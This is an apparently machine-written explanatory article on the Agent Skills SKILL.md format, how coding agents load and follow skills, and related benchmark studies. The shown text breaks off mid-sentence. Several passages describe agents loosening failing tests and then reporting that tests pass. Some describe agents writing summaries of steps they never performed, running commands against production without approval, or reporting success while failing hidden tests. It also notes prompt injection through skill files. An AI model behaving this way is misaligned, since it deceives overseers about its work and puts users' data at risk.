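# Agent skills in AI software engineering: how reusable instruction documents work, and their safety and reliability

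## What a skill document is and where it came from

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent can load when a task seems to call for it. Its central file, SKILL.md, explains in ordinary language how to do one kind of job, and the folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. The format's website, Agent Skills, lists legal review, data analysis and presentation formatting among the uses, but the idea grew out of a programming tool, and most of the early adopters were also programming tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the format in October 2025. A year later, Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reported that more than 70 agent products had integrated it.

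In Anthropic's launch article, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), Barry Zhang, Keith Lazuka and Mahesh Murag compared writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. The comparison describes the file's contents fairly but suits its reader less well, because an agent, unlike a new hire, doesn't remember the guide the following week.

### How a coding agent works

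A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The context window is the text the model can process at one time, measured in tokens. During a programming session, it fills with the user's request, the standing instructions, the opened files and the output of earlier commands.

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. The model alone cannot open a file or run a test, so it relies on a harness, the program around the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for running commands. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request written in an agreed format. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model then produces its next output from the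 longer text.

Suppose a user asks for a fix to a failing test. The model issues a call to run the test, and the harness runs it and adds the error message to the context. The model then issues calls to open the file named in the error message, edit it, and run the test again. The harness carries out every action on the machine, so it can also stop a command. When the session ends, the context is lost. The model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) haven't changed, so anything the agent worked out about the project has to be supplied again as text in the next session. A skill is one way to do this.

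### The published format

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a directory that contains at least a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a header in YAML, a simple notation for named fields, and continues in Markdown, plain text with light marks for headings and lists.

A skill's header must include a `name` and a `description`. The `name` can have up to 64 characters, which must be lowercase letters, digits or hyphens. It cannot begin or end with a hyphen or contain two in a row, and it must match the folder's name. The `description` can have up to 1,024 characters and should say what the skill does and when to use it. The *Specification* gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. Its good example lists the operations (extracting text and tables, filling forms, merging files) and then the words in a user's request that should prompt the agent to use the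 skill. This detail matters because skills load in stages, an approach known as progressive disclosure, and at first only the name and description are in the context window.

The other four fields are optional:

- `license` names the terms of use or points to a file that contains them.
- `compatibility` describes what the skill needs from its surroundings, such as a version of Python or access to the internet, in at most 500 characters.
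- `metadata` holds whatever extra labels an author or a product cares to add.
- `allowed-tools` lists tools that the skill may use with approval given in advance. It is experimental, and products differ in whether they support it.

The instructions follow the header, and the *Specification* does not restrict their format. It recommends including step-by-step instructions, sample inputs and outputs, and notes on common edge cases, and it advises keeping the file under 500 lines. Longer material can go into other files, conventionally in three subfolders: `scripts` for code the agent can run, `references` for documentation it can read when needed, and `assets` for templates, images and data. SKILL.md points to these files by their path within the folder. Authors should keep the pointers one level deep to avoid chains of reference files.

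Anthropic's launch article uses a skill for PDF documents to show what each part of a skill does. Its SKILL.md covers the general work and points to a separate file on filling in forms, which the agent loads only when the task involves a form. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. The agent can run the script without loading either the script or the PDF into its context window. Code suits this job better than a model's own output does. A model can sort a list by generating the sorted version token by token, for example, but an ordinary sorting program needs far less computation and gives the same answer every time.

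### A sample skill for database migrations

A database migration is a change to the structure of a database, such as adding a column to the table of customers. Careless migrations destroy data, so engineers usually rehearse them on staging, a copy of the system that no customer uses, before they change production, the live system. A team that wanted its coding agent to follow the same routine might write this folder:

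```
database-migration/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── backup.sh
└── references/
    └── rollback.md
```

Its SKILL.md could be as short as this:

```markdown
---
name: database-migration
description: Creates and applies changes to the database schema. Use when a task adds, removes or renames a table or column, or when the user mentions a migration.
compatibility: Requires the project's migration tool and access to the staging database
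metadata:
  author: example-team
  version: "1.0"
---

# Database migration

1. Back up the staging database with `scripts/backup.sh`. Stop if the script reports an error.
2. Generate the migration file with the project's migration tool.
3. Run the tests. If a test fails, correct the migration and run the tests again.
4. Apply the migration to staging and check that the application still starts.
5. Show the user the migration file and the test results. Ask for approval before touching the production database.

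If a migration fails halfway, read `references/rollback.md` before trying again.
```

A competent engineer would find nothing surprising in the file, and most of it would make just as much sense on a team's internal wiki.

### Instructions without a compiler

Most importantly, a skill is prose, like a wiki page, and a model interprets it. The Python interpreter gives each statement in a program one defined meaning or stops with an error. By contrast, the harness places the text of SKILL.md in the context window, and the model generates its next action from that text and everything else there. No compiler rejects an unclear instruction, and no type check catches a step that needs a file no earlier step creates. Nothing guarantees that the model will do step 3 after step 2, or at all.

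The standard comes with a small validator program called skills-ref. According to the *Specification*, it checks that the header is valid and that the skill follows the naming rules. A skill with a capital letter in its name would fail these checks, but the migration skill would still pass if its five steps were in reverse order.

Step 3 is harder to interpret if one test was already failing before anyone touched the database. Some engineers would note the old failure and carry on, and others would stop and ask. Read literally, the instruction tells the agent to keep correcting a migration that has nothing wrong with it. Because the file doesn't resolve this, the agent's behavior depends on how the model interprets the step, and another model, or the same model on another day, may interpret it differently.

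More is at stake in step 5, where the agent is supposed to pause before production. The written instruction cannot enforce that pause. If the agent has the password to the live database and the harness lets it run any command, only the model's compliance with the instruction protects the live data.

Bundled scripts give a skill some of the predictability of ordinary software. Given the same database and settings, `backup.sh` performs the same operations each time it runs. But according to Anthropic, the model executes a skill's code "at its discretion", so this consistency depends on the model calling the script correctly.

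Prose still has advantages. The sample skill never names the migration tool, so the same text can work for projects in different programming languages, whereas a shell script would need a separate version for each. According to the Agent Skills site, a skill is also easy to audit, since anyone can read SKILL.md and understand what it does. That seems right for a file of this length, as long as the reader opens the scripts too. But reading a skill only shows what its author asked for, and the agent may act differently.

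Prompt injection means planting instructions in text an agent will read so that the agent acts for someone other than its user. Skills are an obvious place to try it, because an agent loads a skill in order to follow it.

### Context files, tool servers, plugins and fine-tuning

Developers have several other ways to adapt a coding agent, and product documentation does not always distinguish between them. These methods differ in what they change and when the change takes effect.

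| | What it changes | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent skill | The instructions in the context window for one kind of task | When a task seems to match the description, or when the user selects the skill |
| Context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The instructions in the context window for a whole project | Normally at the start of every session |
| MCP server | The tools and live data within the agent's reach | While the harness has a connection to the server |
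| Plugin | The set of skills, server settings and other additions that a user installs together | At installation, after which each part loads in its own way |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | During training, before the session begins |

A context file and a skill are both text, and the same sentence could sit in either. A rule about code style bears on nearly every edit, so it belongs in the context file. The migration routine may come up twice a month, and for the rest of the month it would only take up room. ClickHouse's *Skills*, the documentation of a database company's agent product, draws the same line between instructions that are always on and skills that apply to particular situations. It then offers a setting, `always-apply`, that loads a skill on every turn, with a warning about the context this consumes. With that setting on, a skill behaves like a context file. (The setting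 is ClickHouse's own. It is not among the six fields in the *Specification*.)

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, for instance one that reports the state of a deployment. In *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, Kirschner (2026) uses an imaginary deployment assistant to explain how skills differ from MCP servers. The assistant's skill describes when to deploy, which checks to run and what to do if something fails, while its MCP server provides the health checks and the rollback operation. Without the skill, the agent could roll back a release but would have no guidance on when to do it, and without the server, it might have no means of following the skill's guidance. MCP tools also have a declared input format, so software can reject a malformed request before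 the tool runs, but the instructions in SKILL.md are not checked this way.

Representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel jointly developed Agent Plugins, a specification for packaging skills. Version 1.0 defines a plugin as a folder with a short manifest file, a subfolder for skills and a settings file for MCP servers. The skills keep their usual format, so packaging the migration skill as a plugin changes how it reaches a colleague's machine but not its wording. Each product still handles its own permissions, approval prompts and trust decisions.

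Unlike the other methods, fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training. VentureBeat, a technology news site, presented skills as a way to make assistants good at specialised work without the expense of fine-tuning. The saving is plausible, because anyone can change a skill in a text editor and a colleague can see exactly which words changed. However, the two may not give equal results, since behaviour trained into the weights takes up no room in the context window and does not depend on the right file being loaded at the right moment.

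### From Voyager to an open standard

Researchers had built libraries of reusable skills for language-model agents before Anthropic used the word. The best known is probably Voyager's, a Minecraft-playing agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues described in 2023. Voyager used GPT-4 to write small programs for tasks such as fighting a zombie. It stored each program that worked along with a description, and searched the descriptions for relevant programs when a new task came up. The SKILL.md format also uses descriptions to find relevant skills. But a Voyager skill was code that the game interface executed, and it entered the library only after a check that it had done its job, while the SKILL.md format requires neither code nor such a check.

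Anthropic's version began inside Claude Code. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded Barry Zhang's account that skills came out of a prototype Zhang had built to show that Claude Code was a general-purpose agent. Zhang wrote that a command line and a file system "were all we needed". In its 2026 announcement, Anthropic says skills were also needed because Claude Code handled general knowledge work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that real business tasks require.

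When skills launched on 16 October 2025, they worked only in Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code and the Claude.ai website. According to Anthropic, within weeks developers had published thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders so that Codex, Cursor and OpenCode could use them. This was easier because a skill is only a folder of text files, so any harness that can read files can support skills to some extent without Anthropic's help.

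Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. The next day, Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called it "a deliciously tiny specification" but complained that it was heavily under-specified, citing the loosely defined `metadata` field as one example. The standard's homepage already listed OpenCode, Cursor, Amp, Letta, goose, GitHub and VS Code as adopters. OpenAI was not listed, although VentureBeat reported that a developer, Elias Judin, had found folders of skill files in OpenAI's software with the same file names and layout as Anthropic's. On 20 December, Willison added that OpenAI had put skills into the Codex documentation and that the Codex logo now appeared on the standard's homepage.

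Adoption on this scale means that a skill folder can move between products, but the agent may behave differently in the new product, where a different model reads the text and a different harness supplies the tools.

The Agentic AI Foundation has governed the skills standard since 22 October 2026. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded it as a neutral home for open agent projects under the Linux Foundation. When the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced its formation on 9 December, its founding projects were MCP, Block's agent goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md. The skills standard appeared nine days later in its own GitHub organisation, and Willison guessed at the time that it would end up in the foundation. Any attribution of the standard to the foundation before October 2026 was wrong, though the mistake was easy to make because the closely related MCP and AGENTS.md were already there.

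Anthropic and the Agentic AI Foundation have both confirmed the transfer of Agent Skills to the foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) listed it among four new projects that brought its total to ten. Anthropic handed over the name and logo, the GitHub organisation and the agentskills.io domain. David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag lead the maintainers, who work for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other firms but take part in a personal capacity. Murag wrote the 2025 launch article with two others, which gives the project a good deal of continuity. Agent Plugins is a separate effort and, as of August 2026, had not applied to join the foundation.

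Anthropic has proposed a first roadmap for the standard under its new owner. It covers versioned releases, a formal process for proposing changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. According to Anthropic, people had installed skills nearly 280 million times by the time of the proposal.

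## How an agent finds and loads a skill

Installing a skill only copies a folder to a place where the harness looks for skills. The instructions have no effect until SKILL.md enters the context window, and usually the model has to request the file after seeing only the skill's name and description. A good skill can therefore go unused during the task it was written for, and this happens often. In one experiment, described below, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded all the skills people had written for its task in only about half of its runs.

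### Progressive disclosure step by step

Agent Skills' guide for harness developers, *adding skills support*, describes a loading process that begins before the user types anything. At start-up, the harness scans the folders where skills are kept, usually one in the project and one in the user's home directory. It reads the header of every SKILL.md it finds and keeps the name, description and file location. If two skills share a name, the project's version normally takes precedence. According to the guide, the harness should skip any skill that lacks a description, since the model would have no basis for choosing it.

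The harness then builds a catalogue from these headers and places it in the context window. The catalogue may go in the system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of the conversation) or in the description of a tool for loading skills. It comes with a short note on how to load a skill. At this point the context contains little more of the sample database-migration skill than its description, which includes the instruction to use it when a task adds, removes or renames a table or column, or when the user mentions a migration. The five steps, the backup script and the rollback notes are still on disk.

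Most harnesses let the model decide which skill to load, if any, instead of searching the request for keywords. The model processes the catalogue with the rest of its context, then either outputs a call to load a skill or starts work without one. In some harnesses, the call is an ordinary file read. Others provide a special tool that accepts only the names of installed skills.

The harness responds by adding the text of SKILL.md to the conversation. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps the text there on later turns and does not read the file again. If the conversation grows so long that Claude Code has to summarise it, it re-attaches the first 5,000 tokens of each skill used so far, starting with the most recently used. These copies share a limit of 25,000 tokens, so skills used earlier can drop out entirely.

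The agent loads the skill's other files last, and only if the task requires them. For example, it would load the rollback notes into its context only if a migration failed.

In a large repository, a skill may be stored in a subdirectory below the folder where the session starts. Claude Code does not list such a skill until the model reads or edits a file in that subdirectory. If the migration skill were stored in a billing service's subdirectory, a session started at the top of the repository would not list it at first, and the user couldn't call it by name either.

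### The token cost of 100 skills

Agent Skills estimates that each catalogue entry takes 50 to 100 tokens, so 100 skills would take 5,000 to 10,000 tokens before the agent starts work. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) measured 17,810 public skills and found a mean length of 2,083 tokens. At that length, the full text of 100 skills would take about 208,000 tokens, more than a 200,000-token context window can hold. Loading only the catalogue uses at least 95% fewer tokens.

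Products also limit the size of the catalogue. Claude Code gives it 1% of the context window by default, which is 2,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window. That isn't enough for 100 ordinary entries. When the catalogue is too long, Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the agent and user invoke least. If a full entry takes 75 tokens and a bare name takes 5, the 100 names use 500 tokens and the remaining 1,500 fit about 21 descriptions, so the other 79 skills appear as names alone. A million-token window would allow 10,000 tokens, enough for all 100 full entries.

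Codex allows a somewhat larger skill list. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, the list can take up roughly 2% of the context window, or 8,000 characters when the window's size is unknown. If the list is too long, Codex shortens the descriptions first. With a very large collection, it may also leave out some skills, and it warns the user when it does.

So the number of tokens a growing collection uses levels off, but choosing the right skill gets harder. Under Claude Code's rule, a skill that rarely loads may also lose its description, which makes it even less likely to load. The rarely needed migration skill could be among the first to lose its description, even though a missed backup could have serious consequences.

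These omissions are easy to overlook. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, Crosley describes discovering by accident that five of 84 installed skills were reaching the model without a description, although their files were fine and no warning had appeared. Claude Code's earlier behaviour was worse. According to *claude code skills not triggering*, a blog post from December 2025, Claude Code then limited the list to 15,000 characters and left out any skills beyond that without a warning. The system prompt also prohibited Claude from using unlisted skills. Claude Code now writes a warning to its debug log, and its `/doctor` command estimates how much context the list uses.

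A formatting error can cause the same loss. Authors often put a colon in a description without quoting the text, which can make the YAML header invalid. Claude Code then loads the skill with no description. Typing the skill's name still works, so an author who tests it only that way won't notice that automatic selection has failed.

### Missed skills and unnecessary ones

An agent can fail to load a skill that would have helped, or load an irrelevant one. The description of the database-migration skill could cause both errors.

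Suppose a user writes, "Customers should be able to save a second phone number." The request doesn't contain the words table, column or migration, although the feature almost certainly needs a new column. A capable model might still connect the request to the skill. It might also start by editing the form, discover halfway through that it needs a column, and change the database without the backup in step 1. Even when a request closely matches the skill's description, the agent may not load the skill. According to *Optimizing skill descriptions*, by the maintainers of the Agent Skills standard, agents tend to consult skills only for tasks they can't easily handle alone. Adding one column looks easy, so the agent may skip the skill even though its purpose is to make that change safe.

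Suppose the user asks for help with "the migration from Jenkins to GitHub Actions", two services that run automated tests. No database is involved, but according to the skill's description, the agent should use it whenever the user mentions a migration. The agent may notice the mismatch after loading the skill, which uses a few hundred tokens, or it may start by backing up the staging database unnecessarily. A request to rename a column heading in a table on a web page could also trigger the skill by mistake.

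A revised description could reduce both errors:

```yaml
description: Changes the structure of the project's database. Use this skill whenever a feature or fix needs new or different stored data, even if the user does not mention a table, column or migration. Do not use it for moves between frameworks or hosts, or for tables that only appear on a page.
```

This version follows the maintainers' advice to describe the user's goal and lean towards being "pushy". A pushy description seems right for this skill, since an unneeded backup does less harm than an unprotected change. It would be a poor choice for a skill that deploys software to customers, where loading at the wrong time could be worse than failing to load.

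### How often agents choose correctly

Most tests of skills give the agent a few suitable ones. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) made the agent's job progressively harder. They used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies curated skills for each task, and collected another 34,198 skills from public repositories. They tested three models, each in its own harness: Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 in Terminus-2 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in Qwen-Code. Each model attempted every task three times in each of six settings, and they used automatic checks to grade each attempt as a pass or a fail.

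| Setting | Skills available to the agent | Pass rate, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced loading | The curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated | The curated skills, with loading left to the agent | 51.2% |
| Curated with distractors | The curated skills plus others from the collection, five in total | 43.5% |
| Retrieved, curated included | Five skills the agent found in the collection, which also contained the curated ones | 40.1% |
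| Retrieved, curated excluded | Five skills the agent found in the collection alone | 38.4% |
| No skills | None | 35.4% |

Forced loading raised Claude's pass rate by 20 points over having no skills. The gain was almost 12 points smaller in the third setting, although the right skills were still available and the agent didn't have to search for them. Claude loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when it had only those to choose from, but in 31% when distractors were present, which helps explain the drop. Ordinary users face conditions much like the third setting when a project has a handful of relevant skills among several irrelevant ones.

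The search settings led to further, smaller losses. Claude loaded at least one skill in 44% of runs when the collection included the curated skills, and in 16% when it didn't. Loading fewer skills in the second case was probably sensible, since few of the remaining ones closely fitted the tasks.

Kimi and Qwen loaded skills more readily in this last setting, in 38% and 55% of runs, and both scored slightly below their no-skill baselines. Kimi passed 19.8% of runs against 21.8%, and Qwen 19.7% against 20.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Each setting had 252 runs per model, so Kimi's deficit is about five runs, Qwen's is about two, and Claude's three-point advantage over its baseline is seven or eight. The much larger drop from forced loading to the retrieval settings is more convincing.

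An agent that loads skills more often does not necessarily pass more tasks. With curated skills, Kimi loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude, but its pass rate was 38.9%, well below Claude's 51.2%. Forcing Kimi to load every skill left its pass rate almost unchanged, at 38.5%. Kimi was already opening skills in most runs, so its remaining failures must have come largely from what it did with the text afterwards. The skills raised Kimi's pass rate by 17 points over its own baseline, about as much as they raised Claude's, but Kimi started from a much lower level.

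Liu and colleagues attribute Kimi's high loading rate to its harness. That may be right, but the model and the harness changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The 55.4% result also depends on skills that fit their tasks unusually closely. One task asks the agent to find the days on which certain American rivers flooded. Its three curated skills explain how to download the water levels, say where to find the flood thresholds and supply code for counting the days. Few teams will have skills that match a new request so closely.

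### Searching a large library

A catalogue of 34,198 entries would take at least 1.7 million tokens, so an agent with that many skills needs a search tool. Liu and colleagues compared several methods by their recall, the share of the curated skills among the first results. The simplest method turned the task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and returned the skills with the most similar embeddings. Its top five results included 47.0% of the curated skills. When Claude could write its own queries, inspect the results and search again, the figure rose to 63.1%. With keyword search alone, it was 26.6%, presumably because people describe tasks in different words than skill authors use.

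The best method combined both kinds of search. It scored each skill by its rank in the two lists:

score = 0.5 / (60 + semantic rank) + 0.5 / (60 + keyword rank)

The formula favours skills that both searches rank well. A skill ranked third on both lists scores 0.0159, slightly more than the 0.0153 for one ranked first on one list and tenth on the other. When the search also covered the full text of each SKILL.md, recall reached 65.5%. More than a third of the curated skills were still missing from the top five results, so an agent relying on that search couldn't load them.

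Kang and colleagues built SkillRet to study search separately from the rest of an agent's work. The benchmark contains 16,129 public skills, of which 6,006 form the test library. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each test request from the names and descriptions of one to three skills, with instructions not to mention any skill's name. After automatic filtering and human review, 4,392 requests remained. The main score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right skills appear near the top of the first ten results.

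Keyword search scored 51.7, and the best general-purpose embedding model scored 70.3. A model that Kang and colleagues trained on examples of skill search scored 86.4. Requests that needed several skills were much harder. One small general-purpose model placed the right skill in its top ten for 84% of single-skill requests, but it found all three skills for only 1.8% of requests that needed three. Training raised that 1.8% to 42%.

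Kang and colleagues also found that searching the full text of skills consistently worked better than searching only names and descriptions. Some of the information that identifies the right skill is in the body, which progressive disclosure keeps out of the model's context until the agent has chosen a skill. A separate search program can index every body without showing any of them to the model.

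The artificial requests may overstate how well this works in practice, because their median length was 170 words and programmers often type much less. Better search also did not clearly improve the finished work. Kang and colleagues connected their small trained model to Claude Code and ran 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, five times each. The system inserted the full text of up to three skills whenever the match was close enough, so the agent didn't have to choose. The pass rate was 65.8% with this system and 65.5% without skills, and the average cost of a run fell from $0.86 to $0.78.

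### What the remedies gain

The most dependable remedy is for the user to choose the skill. In Claude Code, typing `/database-migration` at the start of a message loads the skill without waiting for the model to select it. Codex uses a dollar sign instead of a slash. In the forced-loading setting, which roughly approximates a user picking correctly, the gain was 4.2 points for Claude, 9.6 for Qwen and zero for Kimi. But the user has to remember that the skill exists, and someone who asks for a second phone number may not be thinking about databases.

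Skill authors can also switch off automatic loading. Claude Code's `disable-model-invocation` setting removes a skill from the model's catalogue but leaves it available to the user. Codex has a similar option. Anthropic recommends this for actions such as deployment, where the user should control the timing. It also switched off automatic loading for its own `/verify` skill, which runs a lengthy check. Anthropic says Claude could start this skill unprompted before version 2.1.215.

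Authors can test the description of a skill that should load automatically. Agent Skills suggests writing about 20 realistic requests, half of which should load the skill, and running each three times because the model's choice can vary. The most useful requests are near misses, such as the Jenkins request. Setting aside about 40% of the requests while revising helps avoid a description that suits only the examples the author has seen. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports that the company's tool for this process improved loading on five of six public skills. This is a vendor's own test, and the announcement does not give the size of the improvement.

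Another option is to instruct the agent directly to consult skills. A working group at the Agentic AI Foundation found that models often used tools without first reading the available skills, and sometimes failed before they found the relevant instructions. Telling the agent to read the skill first helped, but agents followed that instruction less often as the context grew.

Liu and colleagues also tested two remedies that rewrite the retrieved skills. In the version that takes less compute, an agent rewrites each skill without seeing the task. When curated skills were in the collection, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 42.0%, although the share of runs in which Claude loaded skills fell from 44% to 33%. Qwen's pass rate fell by half a percentage point.

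In the more expensive version, the agent first attempts the actual task with the retrieved skills. It then writes a new set that keeps what helped and adds what it learned, before making a fresh attempt. The agent has to judge its own work, because it cannot see the benchmark's checks. The pass rates before and after this refinement were:

| Tasks and skill collection | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
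| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillsBench, curated included | 40.1% → 48.2% | 33.5% → 26.7% | 26.7% → 30.8% |
| SkillsBench, curated excluded | 38.4% → 37.9% | 19.8% → 23.1% | 19.7% → 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.4% → 65.5% | 50.6% → 56.2% | 44.2% → 49.1% |

In the first row, Claude gained eight points, and the share of runs in which it loaded a skill rose from 44% to 72%. Some of the gain may come from the practice attempt, which let the agent explore the problem before its scored run. Kimi lost seven points in the same row, which shows the danger of self-assessment. An agent that misjudges its first attempt can write the mistake into its new instructions.

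Refinement also depends on retrieving useful skills. Liu and colleagues had another model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the retrieved skills covered each task. Claude's skills averaged about 4.0 in the two cases where refinement clearly helped it, and 3.5 in the case where it did not.

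## How a loaded skill steers planning and execution

Once SKILL.md is in the context window, its text can affect every later action the model generates. According to *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), a loaded skill can influence planning, repository exploration, tool use, code edits, tests and the decision to stop. The text makes some actions more likely but cannot rule any out.

### One run of the migration skill

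Suppose a user asks for a feature that lets customers save a second phone number, and the agent loads the database-migration skill before it edits anything.

The model may begin by writing a plan. Without the skill, it might list the form, the validation code and the new column. With the skill's five steps in its context, it is more likely to put a backup first and a request for approval last. The plan then joins the skill in the context window and influences later actions in much the same way, but the harness does not normally check later tool calls against it. The plan also has to cover work that the skill leaves out, such as the form. An agent that treats the five steps as the whole job could complete the migration correctly without giving customers a place to enter the number.

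For step 1, the model calls `backup.sh`, and the harness returns the script's output as text. If the script reports an error, the skill's instruction to stop makes the model more likely to stop, but the harness would still run the next command if the model called it. The script might also finish without an error but leave an empty file. The skill doesn't mention that case, so the model would have to decide on its own to check the file.

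Step 2 refers to "the project's migration tool", which the agent has to identify. If a context file names the tool, the agent doesn't need to search for it. If the project contains both an old tool and its half-finished replacement, the skill doesn't specify which to use.

In step 3, the skill can prompt the agent to run the tests, but those tests predate the new column and may all pass without checking it. The agent could also run only one test file, or loosen a failing test, and then truthfully report that the tests pass.

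Step 4 is riskier because staging and production may differ by only one setting, such as the database address. The word "staging" makes the model likely to use the right address, but the model can still use the production one. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) discusses an incident in which a database and its recovery copy were both exposed to the same failure, and notes that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities.

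To ask for approval in step 5, the model has to write a message and end its turn by making no further tool calls, but nothing in the skill forces it to stop there.

The model also writes the final report from whatever is in its context, so the report isn't an automatic record of what it did. The skill's five steps are still in that context, and a summary that follows their wording can include a step the model never performed.

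### Where a skill ranks among other instructions

By step 4, the context contains instructions from several people. The harness's developers wrote the system prompt, the team wrote the context file, the user typed the request, and someone else may have written the skill. Tool output can also contain instructions, such as a command recommended in a README. Harnesses label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but the model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens.

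Eric Wallace and colleagues, in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), proposed training models to rank these sources, with the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then text that arrives through tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones and otherwise ignore it. This is mainly a defence against prompt injection, and it predates the SKILL.md format by more than a year.

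A skill has no fixed place in this order. If the model opens SKILL.md with an ordinary file read, the text arrives as tool output, the lowest rank. If the user types `/database-migration`, the model has good reason to treat the steps as part of the user's request. A harness could also put the whole file in the system prompt. The text is the same in all three cases, and none of the format's six header fields sets a priority.

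Suppose the user adds, "Put it straight on production, I'm in a hurry." Step 5 requires approval before the agent touches production. The user may have just given that approval, or the team may have written step 5 to restrain people in a hurry. A strict hierarchy would settle the question by how the skill reached the model, which neither the user nor the skill's author may know.

When no other instruction conflicts with a skill, the position of its text seems to have little effect on how well a model follows it. In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in Codex under two conditions. The model either saw the usual catalogue entry and had to open the skill file, or had the full text in its initial instructions. The second method greatly helped models that often failed to load skills. But on tasks where a model used the skill under both methods, its average scores for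 following it were similar. The experiment didn't test skills that conflicted with the user's request, so it doesn't show which the model would follow.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, independent researcher Dhuri (2026) accidentally found a real conflict between rules. Dhuri gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and small programming tasks, then graded the code with tests the agents couldn't see. One rule concerned idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect, so a payment sent twice results in one charge. Under this rule, any request handler that could receive retries had to require a key from the caller, and the rule gave webhooks and payment calls as examples. Two other rules told the agents to implement exactly what each task asked and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous.

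Three of the agents followed the task as written, but Codex required the key on routes whose tasks had never mentioned one. The hidden tests did not send a key, and Codex's pass rate on them fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. The other agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex passed every hidden test with a neutral file of about the same length, so the content of the rules probably caused the drop. Each combination of agent, repository and file ran only once, and Codex might apply the rule differently in another run.

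Both instructions were in the same file, so the conflict was more about how to interpret them than about which source had more authority. Still, it shows that agents can resolve the same conflict in opposite ways when nobody has said which instruction takes priority.

### Obeying, finishing and doing what the user wanted

Codex had arguably obeyed the rules file. Its own tests passed as well. But it hadn't finished the task by Dhuri's measure, and in 11 of its 36 steps with the file it reported success while failing more than half of the hidden tests. (Those 11 steps come from four repositories, because each later step built on an earlier mistake.)

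Carrying out the document's steps is different from finishing the task, which means producing a result that passes the chosen checks, usually tests in software. An agent could skip the backup, add the phone-number column and still pass every test. It could also follow all five steps, encounter a test it can't fix and correctly stop with the feature incomplete.

An agent can follow the skill and pass the tests without doing what the user wanted. It might add a working field but leave customer support unable to search by the second number, because nobody had written that requirement down. Dhuri's hidden tests can also miss what a user wants, since they reflect one person's reading of each task. A bank that had written the idempotency rule, for example, might have been pleased with Codex's version.

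Compliance studies measure the first outcome, and pass rates measure the second. The third is hardest to measure because it requires knowing what the user intended.

### What agents do with context files

The best trace evidence on whether coding agents obey such documents comes from context files, which avoid the loading problem because they are in the context from the start. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 138 new tasks built from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written context files, and on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which are real issues from popular repositories without such files. The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted each task once without a context file and once with a model-written one. On the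 new tasks, it also made an attempt with the developers' file.

The agents generally did as the files instructed. They used uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to a repository, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. A project whose file mentions uv probably uses uv anyway, which would explain some of the gap, but agents also used more of these tools with a file than without one on the same tasks. With a file, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more files.

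With model-written files, the extra work raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. With developer-written files, the increase works out to 19% on average, from roughly 6% for GPT-5.1 mini to 42% for GPT-5.2, although the paper's text gives 19% as the maximum.

The files hardly changed the share of tasks solved. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4% on average, while model-written files lowered it by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks. None of these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.21 for the developer-written files), but the developer-written files did significantly better than the model-written ones.

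Gloaguen and colleagues argue that agents' failure to follow instructions can't explain the lack of improvement, and the traces support this. For example, many context files included an overview of the repository, but agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach a relevant file as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it even though the text was already in its context.

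Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared ways of delivering the information in a smaller experiment from July 2026. It used 17 tasks from three Python repositories, with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.5. The agents had no context file, the full file in every prompt, or a set of reference pages to open when needed. The last option resembles a skill, although in two of the repositories the pages contained far more text than the context file. Khatri evaluated 288 runs, and these were the pass rates:

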